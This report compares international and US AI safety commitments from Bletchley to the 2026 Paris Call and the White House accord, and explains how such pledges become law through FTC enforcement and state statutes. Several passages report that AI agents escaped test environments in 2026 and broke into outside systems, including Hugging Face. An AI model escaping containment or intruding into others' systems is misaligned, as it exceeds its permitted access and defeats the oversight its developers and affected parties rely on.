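# How Non-Binding International AI Safety Frameworks Are Implemented, and What Deferred Sanctions Do

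## The international frameworks and the terms needed to judge them

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have signed several international texts on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. The latest is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace, and leaders and AI executives joined by video. The signatories promise to test advanced models in comparable ways, to take responsibility for what they build and to warn each other of serious incidents. No court can enforce these promises. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether such texts prepare the way for law or take its place, and about whether a penalty that a government has announced but cannot yet impose changes what companies do in the meantime.

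A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change over time. A *framework* here means an international text, or set of texts, that states shared commitments on AI safety. A *non-binding commitment* is a public promise that does not itself create a legal duty. A *sanction* is a penalty that an authority can impose for breaking a rule, such as a fine or an order to withdraw a product. The Paris Call consists of non-binding commitments and provides for no sanctions.

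### The Paris Call of November 2026

The Dutch government published the full text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), while the Élysée uses the title *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). In one of its three commitments, on evaluation, policy makers, researchers and developers undertake to set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They single out misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with loss of control over increasingly autonomous models. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarks, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (tests in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses).

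Most of what companies promise falls under the commitment on responsibility. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". The wording is looser on other matters. Developers "acknowledge" the danger that users will remove a model's safeguards, and they "recognize the importance" of monitoring, internal red-teaming and reporting lines that protect their own researchers. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is liable after large-scale damage.

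The commitment on information sharing is mostly about early warning. Signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and reporting serious ones quickly, and they will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The firmest promise is that governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

In a sentence worded much more strongly than the rest of the text, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities. These standards are the ones those authorities have established or recognised. Where a country has set none, a company has nothing to comply with, and the sentence adds little to existing law.

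*Compliance* means conduct that meets a commitment, which is different from signing the commitment or publishing a document about it. A developer that describes a shutdown mechanism on its website complies only once the mechanism exists and works. Compliance with the Paris Call is hard to judge because the text has no timetable, so a signatory that has not built a shutdown mechanism by December 2026 has not missed a deadline. The text also has no system of sanctions. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out that the French presidency's communiqué gave neither.

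Critics pointed this out immediately. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA found the declaration toothless, and noted that the signatories had agreed on no shared limits to risk. In Canada, law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that he didn't object to anything in the statement, but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up. Macron, by contrast, said of the same week's work that he and his partners were creating the beginning of frontier AI regulation (Journal du Net, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants*, 2026).

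Press reports disagree about who signed. The official Dutch list has these names:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI, while Libnanews wrote of seven participating companies. The three governments missing from the six-country count are Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reported that leaders of all three took part in the meeting, but it also listed only six government signatories. The three may have confirmed their signatures after the Élysée briefed the press. However, the Dutch government published its list on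 the morning of 10 November, hours before Stanciuc's article appeared, so the shorter count is not simply the older one. The official list is the better authority, but the declaration remains open to new signatories.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

The series began in November 2023, when the British government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Governments including those of the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration there. The signatories recognised "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse of AI and from unintended problems of control, as quoted in Computer Weekly. They called for closer cooperation between governments on those risks and asked very little of companies.

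The more concrete results came in side agreements. Quartz reported a deal to vet companies' models before release and an agreement to convene a panel of experts modeled on the United Nations' climate panel. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, led the resulting scientific report, which had an interim version in May 2024. The vetting deal soon showed why compliance needs its own term. Four major developers had agreed to open their models to the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. In late April 2024, three of the four had yet to provide access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

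Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the G7 group of large industrial democracies published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, which came out of talks called the Hiroshima process. Its eleven voluntary actions include testing systems before and after release, partly with independent outsiders, disclosing risk management policies, and working towards sharing incident reports. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, added a reporting scheme in which companies answer a standard questionnaire on how they apply the code and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can compare companies, but only on what the companies report about themselves. A wider group of countries, the Friends Group, has formed around the process. According to a speech in the Norwegian government's *Japanese/Norwegian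 B2B conference on industrial AI*, Norway sent a delegation to the group's meeting in Tokyo.

The UK and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, which produced separate texts for governments and for companies. Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* reproduces the Seoul Declaration, in which governments called for more international cooperation and risk-based governance. They also agreed to link their publicly funded safety institutes in a network. The UK government said the network would share information about models, their capabilities and their risks, and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents" where they occur.

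### The wording of the Seoul commitments

The companies' text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, is the most exact in the series. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, preserves a copy. Sixteen companies agreed to it. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada and Zhipu.ai from China. Their main undertakings were these:

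- **A published policy.** Each company would publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.
- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess risks across the life of a model, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- **Thresholds.** They would set out the points at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and check whether a model had reached them or was getting close.
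- **Mitigation.** They would explain how they planned to keep risks within those thresholds, including through security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
- **A stopping rule.** If mitigations could not keep the risks below the thresholds, they would undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
- **Accountability and openness.** They would assign responsibilities and resources internally, report publicly on how they were carrying out the commitments, and explain what part outsiders play in the process.

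A *company safety policy* is a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. Companies call this document a safety framework, but we use a different name to avoid confusion with the international frameworks.

Under the Seoul text, each company must set risk thresholds but decides where they lie, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate". The company also judges whether the remaining risk falls below those thresholds. Two developers could therefore comply fully while accepting very different levels of risk. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Computer Weekly that an international agreement on red lines was vital.

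Companies may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, though they should still share more detail with trusted actors. Their approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the change in public. The commitments cover only highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so on a strict reading they do not cover a company's best system if it has fallen behind its rivals'.

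Even so, unlike the Paris Call, the text specifies a product and a date. On the day of the Paris summit, anyone could check whether a given company had published a safety policy and whether the policy contained thresholds. The stopping rule is much harder to check from outside, because a company would have to report its own breach, or comply by not building something the public had never heard of. Signing does not show whether the sixteen kept their word. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but told Computer Weekly that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

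### The Paris and New Delhi summits

The companies' policies were due at the Paris summit of February 2025, which was called the AI Action Summit and no longer focused mainly on safety. About sixty countries endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. France also formed a coalition on AI's energy use and environmental impact, which the Norwegian government announced it had joined in *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (2025). The governments' statement gave companies no safety duties beyond those already due at the summit.

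A year later, in February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, which closed with the New Delhi Declaration. Frontier companies also made voluntary pledges there to study the impact of AI. An opinion column in Mint, *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, dismissed the declaration as a non-binding tribute to cooperation that dozens of countries could sign without changing anything. The column is a polemic, but it correctly notes that the word "safety", which was in the name of the Bletchley summit, does not appear in the names of later summits.

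### The Call for Control of September 2026

Safety returned to the centre after a run of incidents in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models during tests. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* names these events as the background to the statement that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched at the United Nations on 21 September. (OpenAI and Hugging Face would both sign the Paris Call seven weeks later.)

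The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the short statement in full. The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks, but they do not ask companies to slow down. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

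The leaders used the word "mandatory", but a joint statement cannot make a test compulsory the way a legislature can. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not a binding regulation, creates no UN agency and specifies no thresholds. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He said the EU and the US government could act sooner by enforcing existing laws, and that the prospect of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible conduct.

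In its Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish presidency counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch. The published names match this count. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission as its president. The other 19 leaders came from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian country involved, but Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are also in Asia.

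Accounts also differ on whether France signed. The official list of 21 September does not include France, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put the French absence in its headline. The United States, China and Britain were also missing. France may have joined later, since the statement stayed open for endorsement, but the launch list does not support the claim that it was among the first signatories. The confusion may come partly from the Paris Call, whose signatories, including France, cite the Call for Control as part of the groundwork for their own text, which is weaker than endorsing it.

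### What recurs, and what was new in 2026

Testing, outside evaluation and the sharing of incidents come back again and again, in wording that varies with the signatories.

| Text | Testing and outside evaluation | Incidents and information |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Some developers agree to let the UK's institute test models before release | Governments agree to cooperate more closely on risks |
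| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Developers should test, partly with independent outsiders | Developers should work towards sharing reports of incidents |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Companies commit to internal and external red-teaming and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Companies work towards sharing information; government institutes monitor incidents |
| Call for Control, 2026 | Leaders call for mandatory testing before release, with sufficient access for evaluators | Leaders call for shared reporting of serious incidents |
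| Paris Call, 2026 | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Signatories recognise the value of timely reports and a common classification |

The last two rows are seven weeks apart. In September, political leaders alone signed a text under which testing would be mandatory. In November, companies also took part, and developers agreed to support outside evaluation in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company carry on much as it does now. The September text is stronger partly because none of its signatories would have to submit a model for testing. Some of the companies covered by the weaker November text, however, have accepted it in their own names.

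That group of firms is smaller than the one at Seoul. Of the sixteen companies that signed in 2024, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI appear on the official Paris list. The other eleven did not withdraw from the Seoul commitments by not signing in Paris, and the Paris signatories cite those commitments as groundwork. But developers such as Google and xAI have made no promise under the Paris Call about shutdown mechanisms.

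Those mechanisms and the explicit mention of internal use are the main new elements for companies in 2026. Earlier promises centred on release, although the Seoul text also covered training through its risk assessments and stopping rule. After a summer in which models had broken into outside systems during tests, a promise mainly about release would have missed the problem. The Paris Call is weaker than the Seoul text in one respect. Developers promise to have the means to shut a model down, but the text does not say at what level of risk they must do so. In 2024, companies had agreed to name such a level for themselves.

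The other new element is the proposed UN institution, which is so far only an invitation to explore the idea. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to take up the proposal. The signatories in Paris left it out of their own commitments. China and the United States, the two countries that lead in AI, have responded differently. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China accepts international oversight within the UN, though it had not signed the Call for Control, while President Trump told the General Assembly that Washington would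 oppose any "globalist scheme of control".

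## What a non-binding commitment obliges a signatory to do

None of the texts from the Bletchley Declaration to the Paris Call creates a legal duty, but they differ a good deal in what a signatory must do to honor them. The label "non-binding" covers both the promise with a deadline that companies made at Seoul and the looser acknowledgements of the Paris Call, so it is a poor guide to what either requires. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers a better guide, treating the legal strength of a commitment as a matter of degree and splitting it into three properties that can vary separately.

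### Obligation, precision and delegation

*Obligation* is the degree to which a rule legally binds whoever accepts it. A party under a full legal obligation cannot drop the rule when its preferences change, and those it injures by breaking the rule can bring a legal claim. Weaker obligations are common even in treaties. Members of the International Monetary Fund, for instance, undertake only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Obligation is lowest in texts whose signatories expressly deny any intent to be legally bound.

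*Precision* is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it calls for. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is precise, while a ban on reckless driving is less so because people can disagree about what counts as reckless. Some rules are so general that nobody can tell whether a party has complied.

*Delegation* is the authority the parties give a third party to interpret the rule, apply it to the facts and settle disputes. The strongest form is a court whose rulings bind both sides, while arbitration and mediation are weaker. Without delegation, the parties can only bargain. Outsiders can also help carry out a rule, for example by monitoring conduct and publishing their findings, which is a moderate degree of delegation.

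Real agreements mix these properties. The Montreal Protocol (1987), on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is binding and precise, but its member states gave outside bodies little authority to apply it. The Helsinki Final Act (1975), a declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, is fairly precise but expressly non-binding. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is vague but counts as hard law because courts and agencies have the authority to decide what a conspiracy in restraint of trade is. Vague wording is a much smaller problem when someone has the authority to settle its meaning. In international affairs there is often no such body, and Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors a vague norm is meant to govern then usually interpret it themselves.

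They were thinking mainly of agreements between states, but their definitions also apply to companies. The Seoul commitments and the Paris Call rate roughly as follows on these scales.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Low: voluntary | High on publishing a safety policy by February 2025, low on where the risk thresholds lie | Low: each company judges its own conduct |
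| Paris Call, 2026 | Low: voluntary, and often only a duty to "recognize" | Low: no timetable, and no level of risk at which a shutdown must follow | Low: national authorities keep the powers they have, and no new body can rule on a breach |

The two texts differ only in precision, and a precise rule is not necessarily strict. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A sign telling them to drive slowly might slow them down, but a limit of 55 would not. The scores also don't measure compliance, which the scholars deliberately left out of their definition so that researchers could study whether parties keep more legalized commitments more often.

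### The White House accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed a one-page document, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Of the six companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI went on to sign the Paris Call.

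The signatories open the accord by stating their belief that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They then say that each company "should" put in place four layers of controls and audits.

The layer closest to the models consists of "robust internal controls". During training and deployment, these should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". The document does not explain how to judge whether a control is robust. The part about hacking is easier to test because somebody can discover a break-in, as several companies did that summer.

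Each company should also have an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure any problems are fixed. Whether the team exists is a question of fact, but the company decides how many staff it needs and how independent it should be from the managers whose work it checks.

An "independent external auditor or evaluator" above the team should assess the same controls. This part of the accord looks most like delegation, and the National Law Review called it the most interesting. Its article also notes that the accord sets no auditor qualifications, standard of independence or testing method, does not require the results to be published, and gives the government no role in choosing or approving auditors. A company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor and keep the report private.

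The last layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors, which should receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems in them. According to the National Law Review, this has some value because directors would hear about a risk that management might prefer to ignore for the sake of a profitable release. But the accord does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds something serious.

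Every commitment so far is worded with "should". A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the federal body that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticized this wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The negotiator wrote that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can show that a company has broken terms worded that way. The pact's firmest verb, "will", appears only near the end, where the companies promise that they "will meet regularly" to work out standards and best practices.

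The only other firm phrase is in the closing lines. There the six companies concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", then add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires the controls. The remark about codifying does not commit any of them to support a bill. The commitment is harder to dismiss, because it turns a shared opinion about what companies should do into a public statement of what these six intend to do. Anyone who wants to hold a signatory to the accord will probably start with that statement.

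The accord set no deadlines, created no penalties and assigned no agency to supervise it. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of "a tremendous self-policing aspect". It is close to the Paris Call on the three scales but somewhat more precise, because it calls for a team, an auditor and a committee, each of which a company either has or lacks.

### What the December dates added

Two months later, on 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies, and the White House published deadlines. The White House now listed SpaceX where the accord had xAI. The commitments below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) and are shown beside what they leave open.

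| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor tests and when the work must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which "critical areas" the controls must cover |
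| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How demanding the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping the accord | What follows from a bad review |

Precision is the property that clearly increases. Before 3 December, a company without an auditor could say it was still looking for one. From 1 January 2027, a company still without one will have missed a deadline that its own executives agreed to. The controls themselves gain less precision. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), citing the American news site Semafor, reported that the "critical areas" still had no full definition. Since these are minimum *internal* standards, a company could also set them at a level it already meets.

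The pledges remain voluntary, and the signatories' obligations hardly changed between September and December. Some of the verbs are stronger in December. According to Reuters, the White House wrote that the signatories "committed to" having the minimum standards in place. For the board review, though, the companies only "will aim to" have a committee meet. The September text also described the auditor as "independent", but the December sentence about hiring an auditor omits the word. The omission may mean nothing, since the accord still stands, but a drafter of binding agreements would not have accepted it.

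The level of delegation doesn't change, because the auditor is an outsider with no power to order changes and the board committee is part of the company. The task force is the closest thing to an outside judge. Its members can ask on 1 January whom each company has hired, but the accord gives them no right to demand the audit. Still, the company executives in that meeting were dealing with people who hold other powers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that the group has 120 days to advise the president on AI risks and standards. If those days run from Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027, the day after the accord's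 last deadline.

### How a public promise acquires legal force

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences that its text does not mention. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company that tells the public it does something, and doesn't do it, may be deceiving its customers even if it had no duty to do it.

Under a policy statement the FTC adopted in 1983, a company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

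The FTC and several states are currently using this method outside AI, in a lawsuit against Hims and Hers, a company that offers medical care online. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company shared customers' health information with Meta, Snap and others despite assuring customers that it protected their privacy. If the allegations are true, the company's conduct plainly contradicted its claim, and most patients would care.

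The September accord gives the FTC much weaker grounds for a case. If the agency relied on the signature alone, it would have to persuade a court that reasonable customers read "should implement robust internal controls" as a description of what the company does, that the description was false, and that it influenced them. The company would reply that its controls were robust by its own standards. It could also say that it meant to hire an auditor when it signed and later changed its mind, so the statement was true when made. The FTC could respond that the signatories declared the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which sounds like a message to buyers, and that "each of our companies are committed" is close to a plain statement of fact.

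The December dates may have the unadvertised effect of making the commitments easier to verify. The FTC can check on 1 January whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December, without arguing about what "robust" means. However, the White House issued the statement containing that promise, so a company might argue that it made no claim to its customers. Each company has to announce its own roadmap by the same date, and the FTC can then compare the controls and dates in it with what the company does.

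Other limits have little to do with drafting. When the FTC wins a first deception case, it generally can't fine the company. It gets an order, often through a settlement, and can seek civil penalties if the company breaks it. The Supreme Court limited the agency further in 2021, when it ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the FTC could not use its power to seek injunctions to recover consumers' money. The deception rule protects people misled by a claim, but a business whose servers an AI agent breaks into may never have read the developer's promises. For such victims the FTC would need the "unfair" half of Section 5, and Ferguson has set a high bar for proving unfairness. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson argued two years ago that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid.

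He wrote that in a dissent against an order on Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. The FTC has since set that order aside. DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* presents this as part of a wider change that followed the administration's instruction to review old cases that might burden AI innovation. How the FTC responds to a broken promise therefore depends heavily on who runs it and what the White House wants. Congress can also intervene. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that lawmakers curbed the agency after it tried in 1978 to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children.

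### The FTC investigation of 2026

By autumn the FTC had moved towards enforcement. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that lets the agency gather evidence before it decides whether to sue. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

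On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to an agency spokesperson cited in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. An investigation can therefore burden a company before the agency has accused it of anything.

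The accord has no enforcement arm, and the timing of the FTC's probe doesn't suggest that the agency is filling that role. The FTC confirmed the probe one day after the signing ceremony, when no deadlines had been set and there was hardly a breach to investigate. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links the tougher line of federal agencies to a wave of break-ins by AI agents, above all the one at Hugging Face in July. The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it wants to compare what the companies told customers with what their models did. It would use the same method on a broken safety pledge, but so far it has only promises that predate the accord to check. Baker Botts also notes that Trump and Ferguson have both stressed strict enforcement of existing laws, and that the task force is considering how existing liability law could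 apply to AI companies.

### Two readings of the accord, and a hard case

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks that a public pledge backed by existing law may be enough. Companies stay free to choose their methods and auditors as the technology changes, while the FTC can punish those that break their pledges. Cato adds that if something goes wrong, a court can use the audit records to judge whether the company was reckless or had an accident that best practice did not account for.

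The former CFIUS negotiator judges the accord by the legal test for CFIUS's agreements with companies, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The negotiator thinks the accord contains promising ideas but leaves others to create all four conditions. It does not compel signatories to change their behaviour or alter the commercial incentive to keep advancing models.

Suppose a company hires its auditor on 30 December. In March the auditor reports that the controls don't reliably keep the company's models out of other people's systems. The board committee, which met in January as planned, reads the report and does nothing, and the company releases its next model on schedule. The company has met all the December dates but has gone against the September text, under which the committee should ensure that the company fixes the problems found. The report is confidential,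 so nobody outside the company and the audit firm knows what it contains.

Cato's mechanism works well here if the company talks about the audit. If it advertises the new model as independently audited but leaves out the result, the advertisement would be a half-truth on a matter that business customers care about, and the FTC could demand the report. If the company says nothing about the audit, the case is much weaker, and the FTC may have no reason to look. A cautious legal department would therefore say as little as possible. Cato's own article also says that it is unclear who decides whether controls are robust, or whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution, and that vague rules of this kind leave the executive branch wide room to punish companies it dislikes.

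The negotiator's reading better explains why the company can ignore the warning without penalty, since the failure is one of verification, but it is less convincing on incentives. Before the accord, the company's directors might have released the model without any written warning. Now they are listed as recipients of one, which a whistleblower can leak and a plaintiff's lawyer can request after an accident. That makes ignoring the warning riskier for them, even though the accord does not punish them for it. However, the effect depends on the auditor writing an informative report, and a company that anticipates the risk can order a narrower audit. Setting a minimum scope for the audit and sending the full report to a government agency would address much of this without a new fine, and would be the first real delegation in the accord.

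## How a voluntary commitment becomes law

A non-binding commitment *hardens* when it becomes an enforceable duty. This has not happened to the White House accord, but it has happened to the companies' promise at Seoul to publish a safety policy with risk thresholds. California made that promise a legal duty sixteen months after the summit, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, these laws rate much higher than the Seoul text on obligation and delegation, because a state attorney general can sue a company that has no policy. The gain in precision is smaller because each company still sets its own thresholds.

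### Five routes to a legal duty

The most direct route is a statute that requires every company of a certain kind to do what some have already promised, and attaches a penalty. California did this in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the enacted text, which includes a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing safety policies, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Large developers now have the same duty whether or not they signed the commitments at Seoul.

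A statute can also make a company's own published policy enforceable against it. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a "frontier AI framework", the statutory name for a company safety policy. A developer that breaks its own policy faces a civil penalty. This is easier to enforce than deception law, because the state's attorney general only has to show that the company broke its policy, not that it misled its customers.

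A law can also accept adherence to a voluntary code as proof of compliance, as the EU does with its Code of Practice. A company may comply in some other way, but following the code is usually easier than proving that its own method is just as good. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a variant in which the state's emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents with requirements at least substantially equivalent to the act's. A developer may declare that it will follow one of those instead, and it breaks Illinois law if it then falls short. A non-binding federal guidance document would therefore bind any company that chose it. The White House accord could not play this role, because it has no rules on reporting incidents. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer with a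 safety protocol as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with codes of practice.

Lawmakers can also set the aim in law and cite technical standards that engineers or auditors write elsewhere, so the details can change without another vote. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". SB 53 is looser, requiring a company's policy to describe how the company "approaches" incorporating national and international standards. A company that followed few of them could arguably comply by explaining why.

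Finally, a government can write the promise into its purchasing contracts. A supplier that breaks the term can lose the contract or owe damages. This needs no new statute, but it binds only companies that sell to the government. None of the three state acts makes safety a condition of selling to the state. California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a federal agency could displace part of the act through its purchasing terms.

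### From Seoul to three state laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, three months earlier, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that Hochul reportedly threatened to either replace the whole text with California's law or veto it, and that the bill's sponsor negotiated a compromise. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, replaces the original article with one that closely follows California's law and repeats its finding about voluntary practice almost word for word.

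Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed its act on 6 July 2026. Lawmakers estimated that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The table compares the enacted texts with the Seoul commitments.

| | Seoul, 2024 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Sixteen signatories | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
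| Publication | Safety policy by February 2025 | Safety policy, with a yearly review; a report with each new model | Same, but the policy must go into detail | Same as California, with some of the report machine-readable |
| Incident reports | No deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
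| Outside audit | Companies consider outside evaluation "as appropriate" | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes | None in the amended article | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start date | February 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety policy and audit from 1 January 2028 |
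| Halt above a risk threshold | Promised | Not required | Not required | Not required |

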